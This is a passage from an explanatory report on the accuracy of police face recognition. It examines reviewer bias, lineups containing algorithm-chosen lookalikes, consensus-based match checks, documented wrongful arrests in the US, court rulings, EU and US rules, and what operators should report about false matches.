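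That combination worked because the examiner and the algorithm assessed every pair separately and made different mistakes, so one could correct the other. In a database search, the algorithm has already given each leading candidate a high score. Using that score again alongside the examiner's opinion can't correct the error if both mistake the same lookalike for a match. The test also used pairs selected by researchers, not strangers picked out of a million people by a search.

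The two studies are therefore consistent. Specialists made errors on fewer than 10% of hard pairs and about 31% of candidate lists. Each list had eight faces to compare instead of one, and examiners had only 18 seconds, so with more time they would probably make errors on fewer than 31% of lists. Nobody knows how much better they would do, and many police reviewers are not specialists.

### What reviewers know before they look

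Search software often shows a score beside each candidate, and sometimes a criminal record. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (2025) tested whether such details affect how people judge the faces. Each of 149 online volunteers compared a surveillance image of a suspect with three similar-looking people, who were presumably all innocent. The experimenters randomly assigned the three candidates "confidence scores" of 98, 90 and 84. On a scale from 1 to 7, volunteers rated the resemblance to the suspect at an average of 4.2 for the candidate with the 98, 3.6 for the 90 and 3.2 for the 84. Nearly three quarters of the volunteers picked one of the three as the culprit.

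In a second task, the experimenters randomly described one candidate as having convictions for similar crimes, one as having been in prison at the time, and one as having served in the Coast Guard. Volunteers rated the man said to have convictions as looking most like the culprit and picked him most often. These volunteers were not examiners, and only 21 passed a check on whether they remembered the details, so the size of the effect may differ in police work. But fingerprint examiners show a similar bias. When researchers shuffled the results of fingerprint searches, examiners still tended to favour whichever print was at the top.

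This bias can make one piece of evidence count twice. A reviewer who knows about a man's convictions may see a closer resemblance because of them, and report only the resemblance. A detective who then adds the convictions to the case treats them as separate evidence for the face match, although they helped produce it.

*Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* reports that during long sessions or under time pressure, people become considerably worse at noticing that two photographs show different people. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* reports that volunteers trusted face recognition software more after using it. The volunteers who did well with the software's help were mostly those already good at matching faces without it.

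### A lookalike in a police lineup

After a reviewer accepts a candidate, police may show a witness a photo lineup of the candidate and fillers, who are people the police know to be innocent. If the witness picks the candidate, the identification looks like separate confirmation. Argueta and colleagues tested how reliable such identifications are when the search has picked out an innocent man.

The 104 participants were students at the University of Notre Dame. Each learned the faces of six men, one at a time. For each man, the student studied one photograph, then sorted eight others by whether they showed him. The student could continue only after sorting all eight correctly. After a minute's break, the student saw a lineup of six photographs, one by one, and said whether each showed the man.

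Five of the six photographs were fillers. The sixth was either a different photograph of the man or a photograph of the most similar stranger from a database of 500, 5,000 or about 24,000 images. All the photographs were police pictures of Black men, and the fillers for each man stayed the same whichever database the stranger came from.

| Sixth photograph | Picked the sixth photograph | Picked a filler | Picked nobody |
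|---|---|---|---|
| The man himself | 54.9% | 14.7% | 30.4% |
| Lookalike from 500 images | 8.2% | 32.2% | 59.6% |
| Lookalike from 5,000 images | 8.7% | 34.1% | 57.2% |
| Lookalike from 24,000 images | 20.2% | 42.3% | 37.5% |

In a fair lineup, an innocent suspect is no more likely to be picked than any filler. Students picked the lookalike about 1.3 times as often as the average filler with the two smaller databases, which is close to fair, but 2.4 times as often with the largest. They also picked someone from these last lineups almost as often as from lineups that included the right man (62.5% against 69.6%), as if one of the faces looked familiar.

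These figures also give a likelihood ratio for the witness's choice. Students picked the right man 54.9% of the time and the lookalike from the smallest database 8.2% of the time, a ratio of 6.7. For the largest database, the ratio falls to 2.7. If a face match has an even chance of being right before the lineup, a witness who picks the candidate raises that chance to 87% with the first ratio but only 73% with the second. If a database is so large that it contains a stranger whom witnesses can't tell from the culprit, the ratio is 1, and the witness's choice doesn't change the chance that the match is right.

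Confidence was a poor guide to which identifications were wrong. On a scale from 1 to 10, students who picked somebody gave an average confidence of 7.5 when the right man was in the lineup. When he was not, the averages were 5.8, 5.4 and 6.2 for the smallest, middle and largest databases. This is weak evidence for Argueta and colleagues' conclusion that larger databases make witnesses more confident in their mistakes. Confidence was significantly higher for the largest database than for the middle one, but the difference between the largest and the smallest was not significant. The averages also include students who picked a filler, so they don't show how confident students were about the lookalike in particular. Students who picked nobody averaged about 6.9 in every condition.

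The increase in wrong picks is better supported, although it rests on small numbers. Students picked the lookalike in 17 of 208 lineups for the smallest database, 18 of 208 for the middle one and 21 of 104 for the largest. The result hardly changed when the researchers left out lineups where a student had switched faces. But in their significance tests they treated all 622 lineups as independent, although each student saw six of them and only eight men served as targets. The lineups for the largest database used only six of those men, so one or two very good lookalikes could account for much of the increase.

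The results also don't show wrong picks rising steadily with database size. Going from 500 to 5,000 images made almost no difference. A further fivefold increase more than doubled the wrong picks, but it also meant using a later release of the photograph collection.

The students also differed from most witnesses because they had just examined clear photographs for several minutes. Somebody who glimpsed a robber weeks ago might pick a lookalike more often, or might be too unsure to pick anyone. In one case that ended in a wrongful arrest, Detroit police relied on a search of about 49 million images. The best lookalike in a database that large very probably resembles the culprit more closely than any lookalike in the experiment did, but we can't tell from the experiment how often witnesses would pick him.

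Guidelines from American psychologists recommend that police have evidence against a person before putting them in a lineup, and Indiana now requires evidence beyond the face match. The experiment supports such rules, because a search selects the innocent people whom a witness is most likely to confuse with the culprit.

### Is the person in the database at all?

The most damaging errors come from non-mated searches, in which the person in the probe image is not in the database, so every candidate is wrong. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to detect these searches automatically. The usual method is a score threshold, but a threshold that works for sharp photographs rejects nearly everybody in blurred ones.

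One alternative is to check where the top candidate's other stored photographs rank. If he is the person in the probe, they should also rank near the top. If he is a stranger who matched because of his expression, his beard or the lighting, his other photographs may lack that feature and rank much lower. Bhatta, Dhakal and colleagues (2025), in *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?*, trained a small neural network to tell these two cases apart from the ranks of three other photographs. They ran each search twice, once with the person's photographs in the database and once without them.

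With the face recognition network AdaFace, the method was right for African-American men 97.7% of the time with good probes, 97.4% with blurred ones and 93.3% with probes reduced to 28 by 28 pixels. It failed with the older FaceNet, where it was right only 54% of the time on the reduced images, barely better than chance. Bhatta and colleagues report that an ordinary threshold was right only about 71% of the time with good probes, but they had set it to allow very few false matches. In a later study by some of the same researchers, a threshold that balanced the two kinds of error was right more than 99% of the time on good photographs, so the method's real advantage is with poor images.

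The method also needs several photographs of each person. Bhatta and colleagues enrolled four per person, whereas the custody photographs in the National Physical Laboratory's test averaged 1.6. The method can't check a candidate with only one stored photograph, which would rule out everyone in many licence databases. The researchers also trained a separate network for each demographic group and type of image damage, but real street images often have several types of damage at once. Above all, a stranger who truly resembles the culprit will do so in most of his photographs, so the method would probably accept a twin even though it can catch an accidental match between two pictures.

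### Ten algorithms that must agree

In *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching*, Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues (2026) tried a rule that needs only one stored photograph and no threshold. Ten algorithms search the same database for the same probe. If all ten rank the same person first, the rule treats the person in the probe as enrolled. Otherwise, it rejects the search. The idea is that the algorithms should all find the right person if he is in the database, but different strangers if he is not.

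The researchers searched for 2,123 Black men in a database of about 13,000, first with good police photographs and then with the same photographs reduced to 18 by 18 or 14 by 14 pixels. They compared the rule with a threshold set once on good photographs and with an ideal threshold reset for each image quality. No police force could use the ideal threshold, because setting it requires knowing the correct answers. The table applies the error rates they found with one stored photograph per person to 1,000 searches, 100 of which are for enrolled people.

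| Probe | Rule | Accepted, of 100 enrolled people | Accepted, of 900 who are not enrolled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good photograph | Ten agree | 100 | 51 |
| | Fixed threshold | 99 | 2 |
| | Ideal threshold | 100 | 5 |
| 18 by 18 pixels | Ten agree | 78 | 32 |
| | Fixed threshold | 23 | 0 |
| | Ideal threshold | 87 | 123 |
| 14 by 14 pixels | Ten agree | 28 | 17 |
| | Fixed threshold | 1 | 0 |
| | Ideal threshold | 63 | 339 |

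The fixed threshold is clearly better with good photographs. With poor ones it becomes nearly useless, while the agreement rule still finds some of the enrolled people without accepting hundreds of strangers. The ideal threshold looks bad here partly because the researchers set it to make the two error rates equal. An operator who expected only one search in ten to be for an enrolled person would set it higher.

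Pangelinan and colleagues report that when all ten algorithms agree, they have the right person 97% to 100% of the time. That figure covers only searches for people who are enrolled, so a police force that applied it to every agreed match would overestimate how often those matches are correct. In the table, where nine searches in ten are for people who are not enrolled, 29% to 38% of the accepted searches give a wrong match because the person is not in the database.

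The rule's errors also show that the ten algorithms are far from independent. Two of them picked the same stranger in about 35% of non-mated searches with good photographs, and all ten did so in about one search in 18. If each of the other nine had independently agreed with the first at the 35% rate, all ten would have agreed in only about one search in 13,000. Some strangers resemble the probe so closely that nearly every version of the algorithm picks them.

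All ten were copies of AdaFace with the same design and training photographs, and differed only in the random numbers that training started from. Algorithms from different developers might agree on fewer strangers, but they could still share errors, as the systems Geradts tested did. Nobody has tested this version of the rule with such algorithms.

The test does not show what happens in a national database. As the database grew from 2,500 people to 12,500, false agreement became slightly rarer, falling from about 8% to 6% of searches that used good photographs of people not in the database. This was probably because the algorithms had more wrong people to choose from. But in a database of 12 million, the person in the photograph is more likely to have one very close lookalike whom all ten algorithms would choose. The test also did not reproduce the shadows, turned heads and covered faces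 found in real camera images.

### Checks that add new information

The value of a second check depends on how often it wrongly confirms an innocent person who looks like the culprit. Its accuracy on people in general matters much less, because the search has already removed nearly everyone who looks different.

| Check | What it uses | Would an innocent lookalike pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating the same search | The same two photographs | Always |
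| Second algorithm or human reviewer | The same two photographs | Often |
| Lineup shown to somebody who has only watched the footage | The offender's face in the same images | Often |
| Lineup shown to a witness of the crime | The witness's memory of the face | More often than a filler would |
| Height, tattoos or scars | Physical traits the search did not compare | Sometimes |
| Phone location, travel or custody records | Where the person was | Rarely, unless he was usually nearby |
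| Fingerprints or DNA from the scene | Physical contact with the scene | Almost never, unless he had been there innocently |

The checks near the top are still useful for rejecting bad matches. A careful examiner may notice a difference in ear shape that the algorithm missed, and a second algorithm can show that the first one's match was a fluke. But when these checks accept a candidate, they mostly repeat the search's finding that he looks like the culprit.

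Physical traits fall in between. A database search compares faces, so a man's height is largely new information. If one man in five is roughly the culprit's height, a match on height multiplies the odds that the candidate is the culprit by at most five. A clear mismatch, such as a difference of 20 centimetres or a tattoo the culprit did not have, can rule him out. Hair and beard are less helpful, since they may have influenced the search and a person can change them quickly. Argueta and colleagues noticed that students relied heavily on hairstyle and sometimes rejected true photographs of a man because his hair was different.

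Records and alibis can also clear a person more decisively than they can incriminate him. A man who was in prison on the day of a robbery did not commit it, but being free that day is very weak evidence of guilt because millions of other people were free too. A record that places him in the same city adds little if most people in the database live there, while one that places him in the shop at the time of the robbery adds a great deal.

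Suppose a face match has a 20% chance of being right, or odds of 1 to 4. An examiner who accepts 70% of right candidates and 30% of lookalikes approves it, which multiplies the odds by 70/30, or about 2.3. A witness then picks the man from a lineup, which multiplies the odds by 2.7, the ratio from the experiment. The result is a 61% chance that the match is right. This figure is too high, because a lookalike who fools the examiner is more likely than other lookalikes to fool the witness.

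Now suppose the police check phone records instead, and that 80% of culprits but only one in 500 innocent lookalikes would have had a phone at the scene. If the man's phone was there, the probability rises from 20% to 99%. If it was somewhere else, the probability falls only to about 5%, since a culprit may have left his phone at home.

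## How have false matches led to arrests, and what do courts and laws now require?

Police in the United States have arrested at least 16 people after face searches matched them to offenders they only resembled. In the best-documented cases, officers sought a second opinion on the match, usually from a witness or a colleague who judged the same face. They either did not check other evidence, such as the suspect's whereabouts, height, build or scars, or ignored what they found.

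### Two arrests in Detroit

In October 2018 a security camera in a Detroit shop filmed a man stealing watches. The Michigan State Police searched for his face among about 49 million photographs, and the software returned 243 candidates. An examiner chose the ninth, an old driver's licence photograph of Robert Williams, and sent his name to the Detroit police as a lead.

The 243 photographs on the list were the closest matches among 49 million, or about one in every 200,000, so many of the men in them probably looked something like the thief. Williams could still have been the thief despite ranking ninth, but only his appearance pointed to him.

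Detectives showed a photo lineup that included Williams to a security contractor who had watched the footage but had not witnessed the theft, and she picked him. Police arrested him in January 2020 and held him for about 30 hours, according to the *First Amended Complaint* (2026), which the American Civil Liberties Union filed in a later case. Nobody had checked where he was at the time of the theft. The New York Times reported in 2020 that he had posted a video of himself driving home from work at about that time.

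The same force arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking in February 2023, after a face search and another lineup. This time the witness was the victim, who had seen the carjacker in person. Woodruff was eight months pregnant, which the officers who came to her door could have seen. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* notes that surveillance footage showed a suspect who was not pregnant, yet police detained Woodruff for 11 hours.

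### A "93% match" in Jacksonville

Robert Dillon, a crab fisherman from Fort Myers, Florida, is suing the police officers involved and their agencies. The ACLU's complaint gives only his side of the case, but in unusual detail.

On 2 November 2023, a man in a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach asked a girl under 12 to leave with him. The next morning, an officer photographed the security footage on a computer screen with a phone. The man's face was turned away from the camera and partly in shadow. The investigator, Scott O'Connell, sent images from the footage to other police forces, and a sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran a face search. The sergeant reported that Dillon was a "93% match on facial features". According to the complaint, the sergeant did not mention how many other candidates the search had returned or how they had scored.

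The 93% was a similarity score, not a probability. The sheriff's office had access to a Florida database that held over 38.5 million images in 2022, including driver's licence photographs. At an FMR of one in a million, a search of that many images would return about 38 strangers on average, and searching with a photograph of a screen would probably give worse results.

O'Connell telephoned Dillon the same day. Dillon said he lived in Fort Myers, more than 300 miles away, had never been to Jacksonville Beach, and had a scar running from his hairline to his nose. In January another officer showed six photographs to the restaurant's manager, who picked Dillon's and wrote that she was "100% percent sure".

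The manager had seen the man in the restaurant several times, which made her a better witness than most, so the complaint's objection that she did not see him approach the girl is weak. Her mistake shows how convincing a lookalike can be. But she had also told O'Connell that the man was a regular customer, which Dillon could hardly have been, so her evidence as a whole counted against the match.

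If one regular customer in 1,000 lived 300 miles away, compared with a quarter of the people in a statewide database, Dillon's address would divide the odds that he was the man by 250. Even if the match and the lineup had made him 90% likely to be the man, his address would have lowered that probability to about 3%.

The police also looked for Dillon's two vehicles in licence plate camera records and found neither in the county from the day before the incident to the day after. This is weaker evidence than his address. If the cameras record 70% of the cars that pass through the county in three days, they would miss a guilty man driving his own car 30% of the time.

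The file shows no investigation in the six months before O'Connell applied for a warrant in July 2024. According to the complaint, his application cited the 93% match and the manager's choice but left out the phone call, the licence plate search, Dillon's address and the description of the man as a regular. A judge signed the warrant the next day. Dillon spent a night in jail, had to pledge his truck to raise bail, and faced months of prosecution before the charges were dropped.

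McDonald's order records could have identified the man the police were looking for and cleared the one they arrested. The complaint alleges that the man they wanted had probably ordered through an app or online, since he collected food without ordering at the counter, but that the police never asked for the records or looked for clearer footage from his earlier visits.

The same sheriff's office also relied on a false match in a car theft investigation to arrest Jalil Richardson, who lived in Charlotte, North Carolina. He spent nearly three months in jail before prosecutors dropped the charges in May 2026. *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) describes the office's arrest of a 38-year-old man called "Nick", whose case cost him $45,000 and led a court to separate him from his daughter. *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to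 use facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026) attributes the Jacksonville arrests to officers who treated a search result as grounds for arrest rather than as a lead.

### Arrests far from the crime

A face search can identify a suspect in another state more easily than police can check the match. In July 2025, US Marshals arrested Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee, while she was babysitting four children. Police in Fargo, North Dakota, had obtained a warrant for bank fraud after a face search. Lipps had never been to North Dakota. According to the Federation of American Scientists, she spent nearly six months in jail, could not pay her bills and lost her home. Phone or bank records might have shown whether she had been in Fargo on the days of the fraud, which was the first thing to establish. Lipps is now suing Fargo.

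In *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance*, Yu and Wessler describe a similar case in which the police did not run the search. In late 2019 and early 2020, a woman impersonated account holders at bank branches in three Maryland counties and withdrew thousands of dollars. A bank investigator sent her picture to Crimedex, an email list of police and private investigators. Someone on the list ran a face search and replied with the name and photograph of Kimberlee Williams, who lived in Oklahoma.

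The investigator told police in the first county that face recognition software had identified her, but did not say who had run the search or how. The other two forces heard only that the suspect had been "recognized" as a woman already under investigation in the first county. One search of unknown quality led to three criminal cases, two of which appeared to rest on an earlier police inquiry. Detectives compared the photographs themselves and thought the women looked alike.

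Williams had been in Oklahoma with her family, and her social media posts showed her location. None of the detectives checked this or followed up the name on a fraudulent cheque used in one of the withdrawals. Security staff at a military base discovered the warrants in June 2021, when Williams went there on a food delivery with her daughter. She spent six months in jail.

In other cases, the arrested man's appearance or evidence already at a laboratory conflicted with the match. Yu and Wessler report that Michael Oliver, whom Detroit police arrested in 2019, had tattoos covering both arms, unlike the suspect. Trevis Williams, arrested in New York in 2025, was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man the police wanted. In New Jersey, police arrested Nijeer Parks without waiting for DNA and fingerprint results that would have pointed to somebody else.

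### Sixteen known cases, and an unknown number of others

The count of wrongful arrests depends heavily on who compiles it. The Federation of American Scientists counted at least nine as of March 2026, and Yu and Wessler listed 14 in April. The ACLU counted 15 in its July complaint, after Richardson's case became public. Neither Yu and Wessler's list nor the ACLU's includes Alain Vizcay Osorio, whose lawsuit in Kentucky led to an important ruling in November, so the total is at least 16. "Nick" may be a seventeenth.

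Cases also take a long time to become public. The complaint gives both the month of arrest and the month of the first public report for 12 people. The median gap was nine or ten months, and for Kimberlee Williams it was almost five years. Eight of the 12 arrests had taken place by the end of 2023, but the public knew about only six by then. Some false arrests from 2026 are therefore probably still unknown.

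Other cases may never come to light. A case can be counted only if the defendant learns that there was a face search, and the warrant applications for Kimberlee Williams did not mention one. Criminal Legal News' *Digital Parallel Construction* explains that even a well-documented case file can describe the evidence police collected after they had a name, such as a car or a confession, but omit the software that supplied the name. If an innocent person pleads guilty to get out of jail, there is no dropped charge for a reporter to find. Courts can also order officials to expunge, or erase, the record of a mistaken arrest, as a judge did in Nick's case, which protects the person but makes the error harder to count.

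The 16 cases are therefore a minimum. They can't be turned into an error rate, because American police do not publish a national total of searches. If police had run a million searches since 2019, the known cases would equal one per 62,500 searches. If there were another 160 hidden cases, the rate would be about one in 5,700. Both figures would still understate the risk to a person matched by the software, because many searches produce no match or lead to no arrest.

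The error rate would be better measured as a share of arrests that followed a match. New York police made 2,878 arrests from face recognition in their first five years of using it, according to the Federation of American Scientists. If 1% of these had been wrong, New York would have had about 29 wrongful arrests, more than the national list contains. The list is compatible with an error rate well below 1%, but also with a much higher rate if most wrongful arrests go unnoticed.

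A case from Reno, Nevada, suggests that some of the missing cases began outside police departments. *Complaint* (Keyser-Cooper, 2026), from Jason Killinger's lawsuit, alleges that a casino's software identified him in September 2023 as a man the casino had barred for sleeping there. The casino called the police, who arrested him. A lawsuit also accuses Reno police of systemic misuse of face recognition, according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*. If the accusation is true, other people may have suffered the same mistake without appearing on any list.

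IBTimes UK's *Innocent Man Sues City After AI Misidentification Leads to Arrest* reports that the casino has settled with Killinger and that Reno police declined to comment. Burt (2026) notes in *Civil liberties groups join lawsuit over Reno PD reliance on third-party LFR* that the ACLU and the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, have taken up his case.

Most of the people known to have been wrongly arrested after a false match are Black. Some algorithms produce more false matches for Black people, but the known cases don't show how much of the imbalance comes from the software. The imbalance also depends on whom police search for, whose photographs are in the database and which arrests reporters hear about.

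### What the police say, and searches that worked

Police chiefs usually blame the investigation and defend the technology. After Woodruff sued, Detroit's chief, James White, blamed her arrest on poor investigative work. His predecessor, James Craig, told a public meeting in 2020 that face recognition used alone would misidentify someone about 96% of the time, and gave this as a reason for officers to investigate every result.

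Craig estimated this figure from experience rather than measuring it, but it is consistent with the arithmetic for blurred images and a large database. It also shows why the second check matters so much. If only 4% of matches are right, the odds that a given match is right are 1 to 24. A witness's choice that multiplied those odds by 2.7, as in the lineup experiment with the largest database, would raise the probability only to about 10%.

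Critics reply that the search is also to blame, because it picks out a lookalike, which makes a lineup less reliable. According to the ACLU's complaint, witnesses wrongly picked the lookalike in more than half of the 15 cases. Better police work would have prevented these arrests, but officers who followed ordinary lineup practice were using a method that the search had made less reliable.

Face searches have also identified the right people. In June 2018, police in Anne Arundel County, Maryland, arrested a man at the offices of the Capital Gazette newspaper, where he had just shot and killed five people. He would not give his name, and the fingerprint system was slow, so police searched for his face in a state database and identified him. He later pleaded guilty. The search carried little risk of implicating an innocent man, because police had already arrested the gunman, could photograph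 him clearly, and needed the software only to find his name.

The Federation of American Scientists also says that police in New Delhi used face recognition to identify nearly 3,000 missing children, and that the FBI identified or arrested 68 suspected traffickers in an operation with an American child-protection centre. Searches can therefore be very useful, but these totals don't measure how often the software suggested the wrong child or suspect first.

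### Immigration agents

US immigration agents use a phone app called Mobile Fortify to scan people's faces and look up their identity and immigration status. In January 2026 the news site 404 Media reported testimony that the app had returned two different incorrect names for one detained woman.

The error was obvious because the agents scanned her twice and got different names. A single scan would have given them one wrong name and perhaps no reason to doubt it. One reported case does not show how often the app fails, but the Federation of American Scientists warns that a false match could lead to the detention or deportation of an American citizen.

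### What judges have decided

In 2024 police arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in a cheque fraud investigation in Florence, Kentucky, after a detective, Ryan Kilmer, used face recognition to identify the man who had presented the cheque at a bank. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that prosecutors dropped the charges in 2025 after Osorio showed that he had not been at the bank at the time. As in the other cases, police had not checked the suspect's whereabouts.

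Osorio sued for false arrest and malicious prosecution. On 6 November 2026, federal judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss the case. He held that the US Constitution forbids an arrest based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" that someone has committed a crime. For now, he also denied Kilmer qualified immunity, which protects officials from lawsuits for damages unless they violated a clearly established right.

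The ruling came at an early stage, when a judge deciding whether to dismiss a lawsuit assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true. Kilmer denies wrongdoing, and the evidence may show that he had other grounds for suspecting Osorio. A higher court could also interpret the law differently, and other federal judges do not have to follow a trial court's decision.

Meredith's principle also does not specify what counts as corroboration. Besides the match, police could cite a lineup in Dillon's case and the detectives' own comparison of the photographs in Kimberlee Williams's case. If a court accepts either as corroboration, a rule against relying on AI alone will not prevent such arrests.

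The second part of the ruling may help more people. Meredith found "good reason" to believe that no judge would have issued the warrant if Kilmer had fully explained how he identified Osorio. Judges normally see only what the officer chooses to include in a warrant application. Under American law, a warrant may not protect an officer who deliberately or recklessly leaves out facts that would have led the judge to reject the application. Dillon argues that this applies to the omitted phone call and address.

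An Ohio case shows that even a correct match may not be enough for a warrant. Police investigating a shooting thought a man on a shop's camera looked like the gunman, and Clearview's face recognition software matched the man in the shop to a Mr Tolbert. A detective testified that the build, hairstyle, clothing and walk were the same. A trial judge still found no probable cause, the level of suspicion a warrant requires, according to Techdirt's *Ohio Judge*.

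The software could at best show who was in the shop, not whether he was the gunman. If the match had an 80% chance of being right and the man in the shop had a 60% chance of being the gunman, the chance that Tolbert was the gunman would be 48%. Ohio appealed. In NACDL's *State v. Tolbert Brief*, defence lawyers and others supporting Tolbert argued that the detective had deliberately or recklessly made false statements in the warrant application.

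A defendant needs information about the search to dispute a match. In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), a New Jersey appeals court ordered prosecutors to provide it. Francisco Arteaga faced charges over an armed robbery. State analysts had found no match, but New York police ran their own search and suggested him as a possible match. Two witnesses then picked him from lineups. The order covered the software's name and error rates, the original and edited probe images, the database, the analyst's qualifications and the other candidates on the list.

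With this information, a defence expert could find out, for example, whether the police had edited the image until it produced a match, or whether a man who lived near the crime had scored higher than the defendant. Jacksonville officers arrested Willie Lynch in 2015 over a $50 drug sale. According to the ACLU's complaint, he did not get enough of this information to challenge the search. The software had given the match a low confidence rating, but an analyst told officers that Lynch was the likely seller. Lynch has maintained that they arrested the wrong man. New Jersey's ruling binds only that state's trial courts, and it cannot help defendants who never learn that a search took place.

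### Rules on corroboration

Many police forces already have a policy that a face match is only a lead, as Florence and Jacksonville Beach did. The Jacksonville Beach policy requires officers to make their own "identity determination", but the ACLU points out that it does not explain what further evidence they need or how to run a lineup after a face search. O'Connell could have believed he was following the policy when he asked for a lineup.

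Newer rules are more specific:

| Rule | Main requirement | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Detroit settlement | No arrest warrant based only on a face match and a lineup | Agreed in June 2024 |
| Indiana law | No arrest based only on a face match and a lineup | Enacted |
| New Jersey bill | Limits on using face matches in arrest warrants | Approved by a committee |
| EU AI Act, two-person check | Two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it | Applies from 2 December 2027 |
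| EU AI Act, live scanning | No decision that harms a person's legal position may rest solely on the match | In force since February 2025 |
| EU AI Act, searches of recorded images | The same ban for police decisions | Applies from 2 December 2027 |

The Detroit rule came from Robert Williams's lawsuit, which the city settled for $300,000. After a face match, detectives there now need other reliable evidence linking the person to the crime before they can put that person in a lineup. The city also agreed to train its officers and to review cases since 2017 in which it had used face recognition to obtain a warrant. Under the rule, detectives would have needed more evidence against Williams before the security contractor saw his photograph.

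The Detroit and Indiana rules address the most common failure in the known cases. They are less certain to help someone like Kimberlee Williams, because the detectives in her case relied on their own comparison of the photographs and held no lineup. Two of the three forces apparently did not know that the lead came from face recognition, so they might not have thought to apply a rule about it. To cover such cases, a rule would have to require officers to ask how any outside informant identified the suspect.

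At least 20 American jurisdictions, including San Francisco, Boston and Vermont, have gone further and banned police from using the technology, according to the ACLU. A ban prevents wrongful arrests based on a force's own searches, but it also gives up the correct leads those searches would produce.

The EU's AI Act relies partly on a second human reviewer. If each of two reviewers wrongly accepts 30% of lookalikes, and their mistakes are independent, both will accept 9%. But they see the same two photographs, so the true figure will be between 9% and 30%. EU countries can pass laws exempting police, border and asylum authorities from the second review if they consider it disproportionate.

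The ban on decisions based "solely" on a match has the same weakness as Meredith's principle, because an officer who arrests somebody after a match and a lineup can argue that the match was not the only basis. The Act also requires police to get authorisation from a court or a similar authority to search recorded images for a suspect. It exempts the initial identification of a potential suspect, which is how most of the American cases began, if objective facts directly linked to the offence support it.

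The two-person check and the rules on recorded images were due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review reported in July that the Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect that month, had postponed them to December 2027. Until then, European police need not follow these parts of the Act, although data protection law and national criminal procedure still apply.

Britain has had no statute specifically for police face recognition. Forces rely on their general powers to investigate crime, within the limits of data protection, equality and human rights law. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used live face recognition unlawfully, partly because officers had too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to use the cameras. The Home Office opened a consultation on a dedicated legal framework in December 2025 and announced plans for stronger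 laws in 2026.

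## What should operators report, and how should they act on a match?

On 4 November 2026 the Home Office announced that an independent watchdog would oversee how British police use face recognition. The watchdog will need better figures than police forces now publish.

ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2021) is the international standard for testing systems that recognise people. It requires test reports to state the size of the database, the threshold, and the number of candidates the system may return. Reports must also describe the software, the people who took part, the time between their photographs, and any difference between the test threshold and the one recommended for use.

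The standard covers tests, so an operator could follow every line of it without disclosing a single wrongful arrest. The National Academies list questions for operators that go further. They ask whether the public can find out where, when and why an agency uses the system, whether the system leaves a record that others can check, and whether people who believe they were falsely matched have a means of redress. Together the two documents support this minimum list:

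| What to publish | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
| Searches run, and how many different people they were for | More searches bring more false matches, and repeated searches inflate the count |
| People and images in the database, by sex, age and ethnic group | False matches increase with the number of similar people on file |
| Algorithm and version | Test results apply to one version only |
| Threshold and list length, with the date of any change | A new setting can change the number of matches overnight |
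| TPIR and FPIR at that setting, on images like those in real cases | Results from sharp portraits say little about street cameras |
| The same rates by group, with the number of people tested | An average can hide a high rate in one group |
| Matches confirmed, refuted and unresolved | Without these, a match is only a possible match |
| Stops, arrests and hours in custody after false matches | These are the harm that the other figures help to prevent |

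The software version matters. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that the Police National Database ran version 5.5 when the current version was 5.9. Cognitec said its upgrades had improved accuracy and greatly reduced bias. The published test cannot confirm this, because it covered only version 5.5.

Operators should also state the setting used when they report results by group. Science & Technology in Policing's *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology* (2023), a police summary of an earlier test, reports that the live system shows no statistically significant differences between groups at some settings, which helps a passer-by only if the police use one of them.

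ISO/IEC advises against single-number summaries such as the equal error rate, which is measured at the threshold where the false match and miss rates are equal. Few operators would choose that threshold. ISO/IEC also requires testers to estimate the uncertainty of their results but makes reporting it optional. Operators should always report it, because a rate based on three errors is far less reliable than one based on 300.

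### "The search found 1,200 matches"

Suppose a police force reports that it ran 20,000 searches in a year, each for a different person, and that the system returned at most one candidate per search. The force also reports that, in tests with street images, the system found 80% of enrolled people and returned a stranger in 30 of 3,000 searches for people who were not enrolled, a false positive identification rate (FPIR) of 1%.

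The force does not know how many of its 20,000 searches were for enrolled people, but it can work this out from the number of matches. If E is the number of searches for enrolled people, then

0.80 × E + 0.01 × (20,000 − E) = 1,200

which gives an E of about 1,266. About 1,013 of the matches are therefore right and 187 are false, a precision of 84%. The calculation assumes that a search for an enrolled person never returns a stranger, so the true precision may be slightly lower.

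Under ISO/IEC's "rule of 30", 30 errors in independent trials give 90% confidence that the true error rate is within 30% of the measured rate. This puts the true FPIR between 0.7% and 1.3%. Recalculating with those rates gives between 131 and 245 false matches and a precision between 80% and 89%.

An error in the TPIR would hardly change these results. If the system found only 60% of enrolled people, the expected number of false matches would be 183 instead of 187. But the number of enrolled people it missed would rise from about 250 to about 680, so the force needs a good estimate of the TPIR to report how many people the system misses.

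The announcement could then read:

> In 2026 the force ran 20,000 searches, each for a different person, of a database of 2 million people. It used version 4.2 of the software at a threshold of 0.82. In tests with street images at this setting, the system found 80% of enrolled people and returned a false match in 1% of searches for people who were not enrolled. The searches produced 1,200 possible matches. About 187 of these (131 to 245) were probably false, so about 84% (80% to 89%) were right. The system probably missed about 250 enrolled people. Officers have confirmed 610 matches and refuted 90; 500 are unresolved. After false matches they questioned 11 people and arrested one, whom they held for nine hours. An annex gives the results by sex, age and ethnic group.

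The longer version also shows that the force expected 187 false matches and has found 90, so roughly 100 innocent people are probably among the 500 unresolved matches. The force should act on this, because some of them may still be in a police file as possible suspects.

### Measuring false matches in service

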